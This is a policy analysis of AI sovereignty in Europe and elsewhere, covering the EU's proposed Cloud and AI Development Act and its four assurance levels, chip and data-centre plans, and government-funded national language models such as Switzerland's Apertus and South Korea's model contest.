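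Critics of partial control think it fails when a country needs it. A government in a dispute with Washington can't choose which of its dependencies comes under pressure, and securing most layers of an AI system helps little if one of the others can stop the whole system. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, came close to this view when she said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch."

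CSET argues against that worry but supplies some of the best evidence for it. It reassures American policymakers that the United States can keep its allies close through "critical chokepoints, such as advanced chips, cloud services, and models", even as those allies become more independent, but a European official could read that as a warning. Stanford HAI also concedes that looser forms of sovereignty may create a false sense of security, because the vendors keep their leverage.

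Much of the disagreement reflects differences in how quickly each dependency can cause harm. A hospital that holds its model's weights and has chips that will last three more years has three years to find another supplier, so managed dependence is a sensible policy. If it has only a contract with a hosted service, the critics are right, because the hospital would lose the model as soon as the provider cut off service. A government can therefore accept foreign chips and still refuse hosted models for its emergency services.

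A government is in a worse position when it needs the newest model. While ENISA waited for Claude Mythos 5, it could have used an older model on European servers, but that model might have missed flaws that Mythos could find. Managed dependence did not help ENISA, and independence would have helped only if Europe had a model as capable as Mythos, which no European developer has. Stanford HAI suggests that countries pool their work on open-source AI, which may eventually narrow the gap. For now, European agencies that need the best model for finding flaws have to negotiate with an American company, and sometimes with the American government as well.

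## How the EU is trying to reduce its dependence

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order against Claude Fable 5, the European Commission proposed a European Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two draft laws: the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which covers cloud services and data centres, and the Chips Act 2.0, which covers semiconductors. The package also includes strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy system. In *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe can't rely on outsiders for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. CADA matters most for AI because it would determine which companies may run cloud services for public bodies.

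### Chips, open source and energy

The first Chips Act, proposed in 2022, mainly subsidised factories. According to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, it brought in €52 billion of investment and created 16,000 direct jobs, but the EU still makes only about 10.5% of the world's chips, against a goal of 20% by 2030.

The Chips Act 2.0 would also connect European chip makers with buyers in industries such as cars, defence and cloud computing, speed up permits, and support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato expects only a modest rise in manufacturing and thinks Europe is more likely to get better at designing specialised AI chips. Even progress in design would take years to reduce a ministry's dependence on Nvidia.

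The Open Source Strategy encourages public bodies to choose software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Earlier drafts went further, according to Blancato, but neither the strategy nor CADA now makes this compulsory. The energy roadmap covers smarter electricity grids and connecting data centres to them. The European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) adds a plan for "sovereign and secure AI models for the energy sector".

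### Targets and money

CADA's clearest target is to triple the EU's data centre capacity, which Blancato puts at 12 gigawatts today. The European Commission sets the deadline at 2030 in its list of objectives, but at "five-to-seven years" in the introduction to the same document. Blancato gives 2035, which is when the Commission wants capacity to meet all of the EU's needs. The 2030 deadline looks optimistic, since the law could hardly apply before 2028.

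The target for reducing dependence is much vaguer. The Commission wants European providers to have a larger share of the European cloud market by 2035 but doesn't say how much larger, so a rise from 15% to 16% would meet the target.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums that the Commission announced:

| Purpose | Announced sum |
|---|---|
| Semiconductors | €120 billion |
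| Data centres | €200 billion by 2036 |
| Cloud, AI and gigafactories | €100 billion |
| Open source | €2 billion over seven years |

These add up to €422 billion, but the Commission hopes to attract most of that as investment from companies and governments. Blancato's figure of €300 billion for data centres probably combines the second and third rows. The main source of EU money would be a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the 2028–2034 budget. CADA relies on existing or planned programmes. The Commission wants 25 staff to run it, 15 of whom it would move from other work.

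Part of the €100 billion is for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. The Commission announced them in February 2025 and planned up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It received 76 expressions of interest that year, and the EU has since changed the rules of EuroHPC, its supercomputing body, so that it can help finance the gigafactories. In June 2026 they were still an investment goal, and CADA asks governments to include them in their national AI plans. The gigafactories will probably need American chips, so they would relieve Europe's shortage of computing power but not end its dependence on US hardware.

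### The four assurance levels

The Commission had already graded bids on sovereignty when buying cloud services for itself. It scored bids for four sovereign cloud contracts, awarded in April 2026, on eight aspects of sovereignty, including legal jurisdiction and control of the software supply chain. The consortium that relies on S3NS, which uses Google technology, got the lowest rating of the four winners. The contracts were tiny compared with the European cloud market, but they showed that European suppliers could win such a competition.

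CADA would extend this approach to public bodies throughout the EU, with four assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what a provider must do to reach each one:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, machines and data in the EU | Also staff, support and subcontractors | Same as level 2 | Same as level 2 |
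| Foreign control | Allowed | Allowed with protection against interference | Banned, unless the Commission approves the country | Banned |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the customer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software supply chain | Disclosure of subcontractors | List of components, code audits, exit plan | Same as level 2 | Also no foreign control over how components develop |
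| Check | Provider's own assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

At the first three levels, a public body can ask for its data to leave the EU. At level 4, sensitive data must stay.

American hyperscalers can reach level 1 through their European subsidiaries. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to tell the authorities about software flaws that attackers have not yet exploited. China requires this, so the condition is a bigger obstacle for Chinese companies than for American ones.

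At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must show that its owner and its home government can't read customers' data, interrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions. Blancato thinks American companies could qualify through joint ventures with a European majority owner.

S3NS might even reach level 3, because the French group Thales controls it and level 3 allows foreign software. But S3NS would need a plan for replacing Google's software, and Google would have to let auditors examine the source code of the parts that matter for security. S3NS would fail level 4 as long as Google controls the software's development. The same rule could make level 4 harder to reach for European providers that use open-source programs maintained mainly by American companies.

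The annexes explicitly exclude hardware from every level, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia processors. This contradicts an argument, reported in *Beyond the headlines* (2026) by the consultancy FleishmanHillard, that no provider can reach level 4 without full control of its chips.

### What the levels mean for AI models

CADA treats remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but the European Commission specifies that the definition covers only the delivery, not the AI system or its underlying model.

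If a ministry sends requests to an American lab's servers in Dublin, the levels apply to the service that answers them. A lab under US control could offer such a service at level 1, and perhaps at level 2 with strong enough protection. If a European cloud company instead installs an open-weight model on its own machines, the levels apply to that company and its software. Even at level 4, the model could come from Meta or from China's Moonshot.

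The levels therefore address two fears about American AI, access to data and loss of service, but not the fear that a model might favour its developer's country. From level 2 upwards, providers must not let foreign organisations train their AI systems on data from the service. This protects the ministry's data but does not regulate what went into the model the ministry uses. The EU AI Act regulates models, but the Commission notes that it does not cover sovereignty.

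A separate purchasing rule does cover AI systems. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that earned none of those points would still beat a European rival if it led by more than 15 points on the other criteria. With a smaller lead, it could lose because of the European bonus, although CADA says the bonus must not be decisive. The courts would probably have to resolve that conflict.

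### Who chooses the level, and who checks

Each national government would have a year after the law enters into force to identify which public activities that use cloud services help to preserve public order. It would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. Everything else would need only level 1. Governments would repeat this at least every two years, and EU institutions would do the same for their own work.

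The Commission would write the method and could impose a different level if it found a government's choice inadequate. A public body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so.

Providers can assess themselves for level 1. Small companies' declarations count immediately throughout the EU, while larger companies also need approval from a national authority. For the higher levels, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor, whose fee must not depend on the result. The authority in the country where the provider has its main European office then examines the evidence. Authorities in other countries have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle a dispute between them.

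A provider must report any change that might affect its level, and the auditor and the authority can withdraw their approval. Authorities can also fine a provider that breaks the rules, and its customers can claim compensation. But each country sets its own fines, and CADA sets no minimum. The fines apply only to providers, though a ministry that bought an unapproved service might face a legal challenge from a rival bidder.

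Fines would be of little use in a dispute like the one in June. If the US government ordered an American-controlled provider at level 2 to cut off a ministry, the provider could face criminal penalties in the United States for refusing and a fine in Europe for obeying. Anthropic obeyed the order it received within hours. Level 2 protects a ministry only if the European operation can keep the service running against its American owner's wishes.

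### Approved countries

The Commission can let providers from a foreign country apply for level 3 if the country meets all of these conditions:

- The EU recognises its protection of personal data as adequate.
- Its powers over providers do not conflict with EU rules on access to other data.
- It cannot make providers disrupt their services, or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
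- It has no measures that stop providers from supplying the latest technology.
- Its cloud market is open to European services.
- It gives European cloud services equal access to public contracts.

The United States would struggle to qualify. The CLOUD Act creates a problem with access to data, and in the June order the US government stopped a provider from supplying its latest technology. The EU also accepts US protection of personal data as adequate only for companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Court of Justice may annul.

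While preparing CADA, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All three look more likely to qualify, but a strict reading of the conditions could exclude even the UK, because it can make its companies apply British sanctions. National governments would vote on each decision in a committee, so a country's relations with the EU would probably matter as well as its laws. The Commission would have to suspend or withdraw its approval if a country stopped meeting the conditions.

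### The levels applied to three workloads

Suppose a city council has an assistant on its website that answers questions about rubbish collection and museum opening hours. These questions have little to do with public order, so level 1 would be enough. The council could use an American model on Microsoft's servers in Dublin. US authorities might still obtain the conversations with a warrant, and a US order could stop the assistant. Neither would do much damage, because residents could find the same information on the website. If the council later let the assistant handle benefit claims, the government would need to reconsider the level.

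The right level for a tax authority's case files is less clear. They contain details about millions of people and companies, and a long loss of access to them could delay tax collection. A government could reasonably choose level 2 if the authority only stores the files in the cloud, because the authority can encrypt them and keep the keys away from the provider's American owner.

If the authority also wants a model to summarise the files, the provider's machines must decrypt them first. An American-owned provider would then have to show that its parent company can't read the text while the model processes it. Confidential computing might be enough, but an auditor would have to trust a much more complicated set of protections. Level 3 is the safer choice for this work, because a provider under European control has no American parent that could order it to hand over the text.

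Level 4 is the obvious choice for a defence system that plans the movement of troops and ammunition. The Commission's method must explain how governments should use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence. A European company would run the system with staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign company could control its software. The system could still use American chips and a foreign open-weight model. The army would have to do its own tests of the model for errors and hidden behaviour, because the cloud's level 4 approval would not cover them.

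### No duty to buy European

The United States has favoured American products in federal purchasing since the Buy American Act of 1933, but CADA has no comparable rule for European cloud services. Blancato attributes this to fear of American retaliation, and the fear is reasonable. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December, the US Trade Representative named SAP and Mistral among the European companies that might face restrictions. The chip threat was especially serious for the EU, which needs American chips for the data centres it wants to build.

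EU governments also disagree, with France favouring a European preference and Germany wanting a more inclusive approach. France has well-known cloud companies that would benefit from a preference, and it already has a strict certification scheme, SecNumCloud. Germany exports more to the United States, so it has more to lose in a trade dispute. An earlier attempt to include sovereignty requirements in an EU cloud security certificate ran into similar disagreements, and the EU still hasn't adopted the certificate.

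The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement also limits the EU, which has promised other members, including the United States, access to many public contracts. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. The Commission relies on them in CADA, so governments would have to connect a workload to public order before requiring level 2 or above.

Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that this requirement leaves too much public work at level 1, which makes CADA more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. The technology trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The European Parliament's research service reports that others, mostly from outside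 the EU, also consider the proposal discriminatory.

Both complaints have some basis, because they concern different levels. Level 1 would let American companies keep a lot of routine work, while level 3 would exclude them almost completely. Blancato expects only 1% of public-sector data to need level 4. CADA's effect will therefore depend mostly on how much work governments put at level 3. If they put hospitals and tax authorities there, European providers could gain a large new market. If they mostly choose level 2, American technology will remain common, though often with a European company in charge.

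### Data-centre zones, enforcement and cost

CADA would make each country where companies are building data centres set aside at least one "acceleration zone", where permits would take no more than 12 months. American companies could use these zones too. Blancato warns that this may strengthen the hyperscalers, which are already spending hundreds of billions on data centres in Europe and elsewhere. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, also fears that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects. Its members have an interest in this argument because they want faster permits for their own sites outside the zones, but a hyperscaler can afford more land and electricity than a small European rival.

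CADA contains no preference for European owners, so the zones could increase both computing power and American control. The Commission can reply that Europe needs the capacity whoever builds it. CADA also bans companies from reserving space in the zones just to speculate or to keep competitors out. The Commission could do more for European suppliers through its separate list of strategic projects, where using chips designed or made in the EU counts in a project's favour.

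Uneven enforcement is another worry. Blancato expects hyperscalers to look for contracts in more lenient countries, because national governments choose the levels and national authorities approve the providers. Ireland, for example, has a large American technology industry that it may not want to upset. The Commission's power to overrule governments and authorities is a reasonable answer, provided that it uses the power even when a member state objects. Member states would still set the size of fines.

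The Commission expects lower long-term IT costs and faster purchasing to make up for public bodies' compliance costs. That may be too hopeful for the first few years. A tax authority that moves its files will have to pay for the transfer, retrain its staff and perhaps run two systems for several months. European providers must also pay for audits and spread their costs over fewer customers than Amazon does. CADA allows an exception when the required level would lead to "disproportionate cost", but it doesn't define the term. If governments interpret it broadly, many public bodies could stay with their current providers.

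### Weaker tools for defence

A defence ministry that can't use American hosted models may end up with less capable software than its allies or enemies. Open-weight models trail by a few months, which could matter a great deal in finding software flaws. ENISA had no European substitute for that work while it waited for Claude Mythos 5.

CADA allows an exception if no approved service can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists. But a defence ministry that uses the exception to buy a hosted American model risks losing access to it, perhaps during a conflict in which the US government disagrees with the ministry. For planning troop movements, a slightly weaker model that keeps working is probably more useful than the best model if access to the best one could be cut off.

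A European ministry could also ask a US lab for fixed copies of a model that the lab can't alter or switch off, as the Pentagon got from Anthropic. Running them on a level 4 cloud would give the ministry a frontier model without a connection to the lab's servers. The ministry would need the lab's agreement and perhaps a US export licence, and it would still depend on the lab for new versions.

### Closer to Washington on chips

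The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on minerals and AI hardware, in the same month as the sovereignty package. The *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's association, reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined.

CADA and Pax Silica mostly concern different layers, so joint US-EU work on hardware is less at odds with reducing dependence on the United States than it looks. CADA covers who runs cloud services and leaves out chips. Pax Silica covers the supply of hardware, where Europe also depends on China for materials such as gallium and germanium. It gives the EU partners for securing those supplies, but it also ties European data centres more closely to the US government, which has threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital laws it dislikes. That makes a tougher version of CADA riskier.

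### The change of course in September

In September 2026, von der Leyen said Europe need not build the frontier technology to gain the most from it. In June, the Commission had described frontier AI as "critical strategic assets" and wanted Europe to develop more of it. CADA would support frontier projects in which at least three member states pool their computing time. The EU would at least match the time they contribute if it had enough capacity. These projects are separate from OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded effort to train open models for European languages.

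The economic case for the September position is good. A factory can use AI to reduce waste, and a hospital can use it to write discharge letters, even if the model isn't European. European companies also have far less money to spend on training than the leading American labs. If good models keep getting cheaper, helping more organisations use them may bring larger gains than trying to build the best one.

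The main objection is that Europe can gain from foreign technology only while it has access to it. Two weeks after the Commission presented its package, no European customer could use Claude Fable 5. The EU would also have less to offer in negotiations without a comparable model of its own, as it found when it sought access to Mythos.

These arguments apply to different kinds of work. Europe can rely on older or open-weight models for most office tasks, so von der Leyen is probably right about most of the economic gains. Cyber security is the strongest exception, and CADA already names it as a priority for frontier projects. But CADA gives those projects no fixed budget, so they would be easy to neglect if the Commission now focuses on getting companies to use AI.

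### Parliament and the Council

CADA needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Both were still working on it in late November 2026. The Council had asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. Its members were still pressing for less dependence on foreign providers in November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

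The final law could be weaker than the proposal. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reports that American providers are giving European customers more local control while trying to influence the text, and warns that the advantage for European competitors may disappear. Even after the law passes, the Commission must review the criteria for the four levels at least every 18 months and could change them, though Parliament or the Council could block a change.

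If they agree on CADA by the end of 2027, governments will have until the end of 2028 to finish their first risk assessments. A tax authority that then has to leave its American provider could take until the end of 2029 to move.

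## National language models: reasons, costs and results

CADA would influence which companies run a European ministry's cloud, but the model on that cloud could still come from an American or Chinese developer. Many governments, in Europe and elsewhere, are now paying for language models of their own. Some want protection from US government decisions, while others would want a national model whatever their relations with the United States.

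### Why governments want their own models

Models learn mostly from text, and far more text exists in English than in Slovak or Lao, so most models work less well in smaller languages. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, reports that Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources, such as large collections of text, and Lithuania almost €10 million. Both would have reason to spend it even if they trusted every American lab, because a foreign company has little to gain from improving its models in Estonian or Lithuanian. Distrust plays some part, since a government may not want foreigners to decide how a model describes its country's history, but that objection applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones.

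Another common reason for building national language models is to support domestic industry. In 2022 Spain set aside €1 billion over five years to promote its languages, with the stated aim of dominating AI services in Latin America. Its motive there is competition with American companies rather than fear of them.

Prestige is harder to document as a motive, because few ministers admit to it. In January 2026, the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". Kayser-Bril compares such projects to the dictionaries and official languages that states have long used to build a nation.

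Distrust of the United States matters most in the security case for national models. Chatham House, a British think tank, says mistrust of American data law is a growing reason for middle powers to invest in their own computing capacity and in open-source models. The June order against Anthropic added the fear of being cut off. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order. South Korea responded within weeks. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that on 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a Korean model for cyber defence by the end of the year.

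Distrust of the US was often less of a motive for older projects. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the national models of Singapore and Switzerland, recall in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that Singapore decided in late 2022 to build its own model mainly to learn how to train language models. Concern about sending sensitive data to foreign APIs was a secondary reason.

### Two ways to build

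A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them by training on trillions of tokens of text. This first stage, called pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The developer then trains the model on examples of questions and good answers so that it follows instructions.

The cheaper way is to start from a base model that another developer has already pretrained. The new developer continues the training on text in, say, Khmer and Burmese, then adds questions and answers in those languages. Lu and colleagues give figures for one large model of each kind, both with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights):

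| | Apertus (Switzerland) | SEA-LION v3 (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Meta's Llama |
| Text | About 15 trillion tokens | 200 billion tokens, plus about 17 million question-and-answer pairs |
| Processor time | About 6 million hours | About 76,000 hours |

Singapore used roughly an eightieth of the processor time of the Swiss run because it started from Llama 3, which Meta had already spent about 6.4 million processor-hours pretraining at this size. The published costs of Olmo 3.1, an American fully open model, imply a rate of $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, the Swiss run would cost about $12 million and Singapore's about $150,000.

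Developing a model costs more than its final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developers use 1.2 to 4 times as much computing power in total as in the final run, because they need experiments to find the right settings. Staff and data add to the cost. Engineers also have to deal with interruptions, and Meta's faced 419 unexpected ones in 54 days when training a larger Llama model. A government will have more trouble finding engineers who can keep thousands of processors working together than it will have buying the processors.

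A country that builds its model on Llama depends on Meta, much as K2 Think's developers depended on Alibaba. Both companies have signalled that they may keep newer models closed, so the country may not get a better base later. Licences can also restrict how a model is used. Singapore trained the first version of its model from scratch partly because Meta's licence for the original LLaMA did not allow commercial use.

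Training from scratch removes these problems but, as with K2 Horizon, not the dependence on American chips.

### The Sovereign AI Index

In its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project must have material government support, documented in a source such as a law or contract. It must treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy or culture, and it must fund computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. The government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, CNAS relies on other evidence, such as the size of the model.

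CNAS leaves out projects that started before December 2022 and ordinary purchases of commercial AI. It includes projects that governments have formally announced but not begun, so its totals reflect plans as well as working technology. The totals also give a $300,000 model the same weight as a $300 million one.

The first edition, with data to January 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty were language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an analysis by one of the Index's co-authors, found that 40 of the 50 disclosed how they were building. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 used a base model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a base model reported 36 uses between them, because some combined several models:

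| Base model | Developer's country | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | United States | 14 |
| Mistral, including Mixtral | France | 7 |
| Gemma (Google) | United States | 6 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5 |
| Whisper (OpenAI), for speech | United States | 3 |
| Other | – | 1 |

American models thus made up nearly two-thirds of the total, and some were used in projects meant to reduce dependence on American technology. The trend in 2025 favoured China more than Europe. No new project chose Mistral after Poland's PLLuM in February, while Qwen gained one new project each quarter, including K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates. The weights of 43 of the 50 models are public or planned for release.

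CNAS has since updated the Index to June 2026. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, also from CNAS, puts the number of model projects at about 63 and finds Llama in 14 of the 25 that disclose a base model. CNAS was now counting projects instead of uses, so this apparently larger share is not directly comparable with January's. The number of Llama projects does not seem to have grown, which suggests that few new projects use it.

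CNAS also reports that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and attributes this to fear that foreign providers will cut off access. The fear is plausible, but the latest figures add little support, because CNAS counted 21 such models in June and the January data already contained 21 if the four mixed projects are included. The June order can't explain the wider surge either, because governments launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which had less than three weeks left when Lutnick sent his letter.

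About half of all the infrastructure and model projects have an American partner, and Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a fully open model from the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project began after Switzerland opened Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia processors, and researchers wanted to find out whether it could train a large language model. They also wanted to keep some control over an important technology and to show that a developer can respect the owners of its training data. When they released the model in September 2025, Martin Jaggi of EPFL said the aim was a blueprint for "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" AI (Swisscom, 2025).

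The Apertus team used only public web data and filtered it heavily to comply with its own data rules. *Apertus* (2026) reports a total of 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. The team also used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation during training. This makes it harder for the model to memorise passages word for word, so it is less likely to reproduce private or copyrighted text. The team released two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also handle images and audio.

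A year after the launch, Apertus had more than four million downloads. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* warns that this is a poor measure of actual use, because one programmer can download the same model many times. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 models that others had derived from it. Seventy deployments is a modest number for a free model, though there must be others he hasn't heard of.

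The best-known user of Apertus is the canton of Ticino, which has chosen it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't send them to just any online service. CNAS reports that Ticino's specially trained version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. The local company Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for its clients' translations between Switzerland's four national languages. Artificialy sells services based on Apertus, but it could sell the same services with Llama or Qwen, so its preference is some evidence that Apertus translates these languages well.

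Ticino could have kept its documents private by running any open-weight model on its own servers. Apertus also offers better coverage of the languages the canton needs, and outsiders can inspect its training data. This openness also attracted the developers of SEA-LION, who made a version of their model from Apertus, and a newsroom in Basel that uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

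Apertus is well behind in other work. In the developers' tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model did much worse at programming, mathematics and reasoning than open-weight models of similar size. Artificialy's Federico Magnolfi estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better than the first version, but it still made too many statements that its sources didn't support, and Liip has not used it for clients.

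Part of the gap comes from Apertus's principles. Leslie Teo, who works on SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that a truly open model has to do without some data, which lowers its performance. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the Apertus project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". By that standard it has done reasonably well, but it will disappoint a ministry that wants one model for everything.

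### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to develop a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied, and the five chosen were led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. About every six months, judges were to eliminate the weakest group and give its resources to the others, until two remained (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*).

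The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors for the three teams that lacked their own. It also spent about $45 million on data, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the government was investing around 200 billion won ($136 million) when the teams showed their first models in December 2025.

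The first round ended in an argument about what counts as a Korean model. Naver had trained its main language model itself but had used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. The government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every part themselves. It disqualified Naver, which said it could easily have replaced the components. NC AI had finished last and was also eliminated, so the government held an extra competition and brought in Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

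Motif's model then scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that it scored 47 points, against 63 for the leading Claude Opus model and 61 for GPT-5.6. It would have needed more than 57 to meet the 95% target. The index doesn't measure ability directly, but the best Korean model was far from the target.

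The judges eliminated Motif anyway on 18 August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). LG went through, although its model had the lowest index score (Kim, 2026). Test results counted for only 40% of the marks, and Motif came last in both the expert review (35%) and the user tests (25%).

Kan and colleagues call this baffling. They point out that the testers knew which company had made each model, and that the experts scored criteria such as "ecosystem impact", which suit large companies. The government can reply that high test scores don't guarantee a useful product, and that SK Telecom had already supplied a model for defence work. But hiding the companies' names from the testers would have taken almost no effort and made the result much easier to defend.

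By then the government was having doubts about the contest itself. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said officials and companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. Mythos made the 95% target both harder and more important to reach. Bae wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Han Dong-hoon, an opposition-minded independent lawmaker, disputed the government's explanation, writing that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

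On 2 October Ryu announced a separate frontier programme. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the budget of the contest. The state would receive shares in return, possibly in a new company set up for the purpose, and private investors would have to match its money. About 3.9 trillion won, more than four-fifths of the state's investment, would buy 10,000 Vera Rubin processors from the American company Nvidia, and 0.8 trillion would go towards training data.

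The programme is due to start in March 2027. The ministry would choose a developer as early as February, once the National Assembly had passed the budget in December, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). President Lee Jae Myung's budget plan also includes 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026).

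The contest will continue alongside the frontier programme, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. The contest's two winners, expected in February, can join that programme or concentrate on industrial uses. Bae argues that a factory often needs a cheap, fast and secure model more than a huge one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the division will last, saying that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably choose its model over the contest winners' (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

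Bae's argument holds for work where speed and cost matter most, but a frontier developer could shrink its own model for that work. The government would then pay two sets of teams to solve the same problem.

### Southeast Asia, India and the EU

Singapore, unlike South Korea, decided to adapt open models instead of training its own from scratch. It had trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch in two small sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. This taught the developers how to build a model, but they didn't have enough legally usable text to keep up with the large labs. For the second and third versions, they took open base models and trained them further on text in the region's languages. The models reached 70 billion parameters, but the developers cut the fourth version to 27 billion because users in the region wanted a model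 that was cheaper to run.

Some of the most useful work was on data and testing. The team couldn't find good tests for Lao or Khmer, so it wrote its own. It also collected information through interviews, because little was available online about subjects such as rural farming. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped train the models and have made local versions.

India has 11 projects in the Index, more than any other country. One result is Chariot-1, released in November 2026, which its developers trained from scratch. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes how they dealt with a problem in software designed mainly for English, which may split a Hindi word into many small tokens. The model has to process each token, so the same request takes longer and costs more in Hindi.

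The Chariot team mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts to 350 shared letters, so Indian text needed up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method. Performance in Indian languages rose by 5 to 8% for the same computing power, with no loss in English or programming. These changes could make AI noticeably cheaper for people who write in Tamil or Bengali, though they don't bring Chariot-1 level with the best American models.

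The EU's OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 research institutes, companies and supercomputing centres. In its first year it produced 2-billion-parameter models, mainly for research, and several datasets. One dataset, MixtureVitae, contains only permissively licensed text, yet models trained on it matched or outperformed models trained on strong datasets without that restriction. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model for the summer and a larger one later. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, who coordinates the project, said it still needed more computing power for the final models.

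### The charge of waste

Critics of national models argue that anyone can download a better open-weight model for free, and that a national one may be out of date before civil servants get to use it. CNAS reports that every model in its Index that a government trained from scratch is far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A national model also has to attract users. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 88% of the business market for model APIs in 2025, and warn that a government model with few users is poor value.

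However, the amounts are often small. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing power for its model, including experiments, which they think any major country could afford. But a low price doesn't mean a project is worth doing, and it can leave out public resources the project uses. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, which other scientists would like to use.

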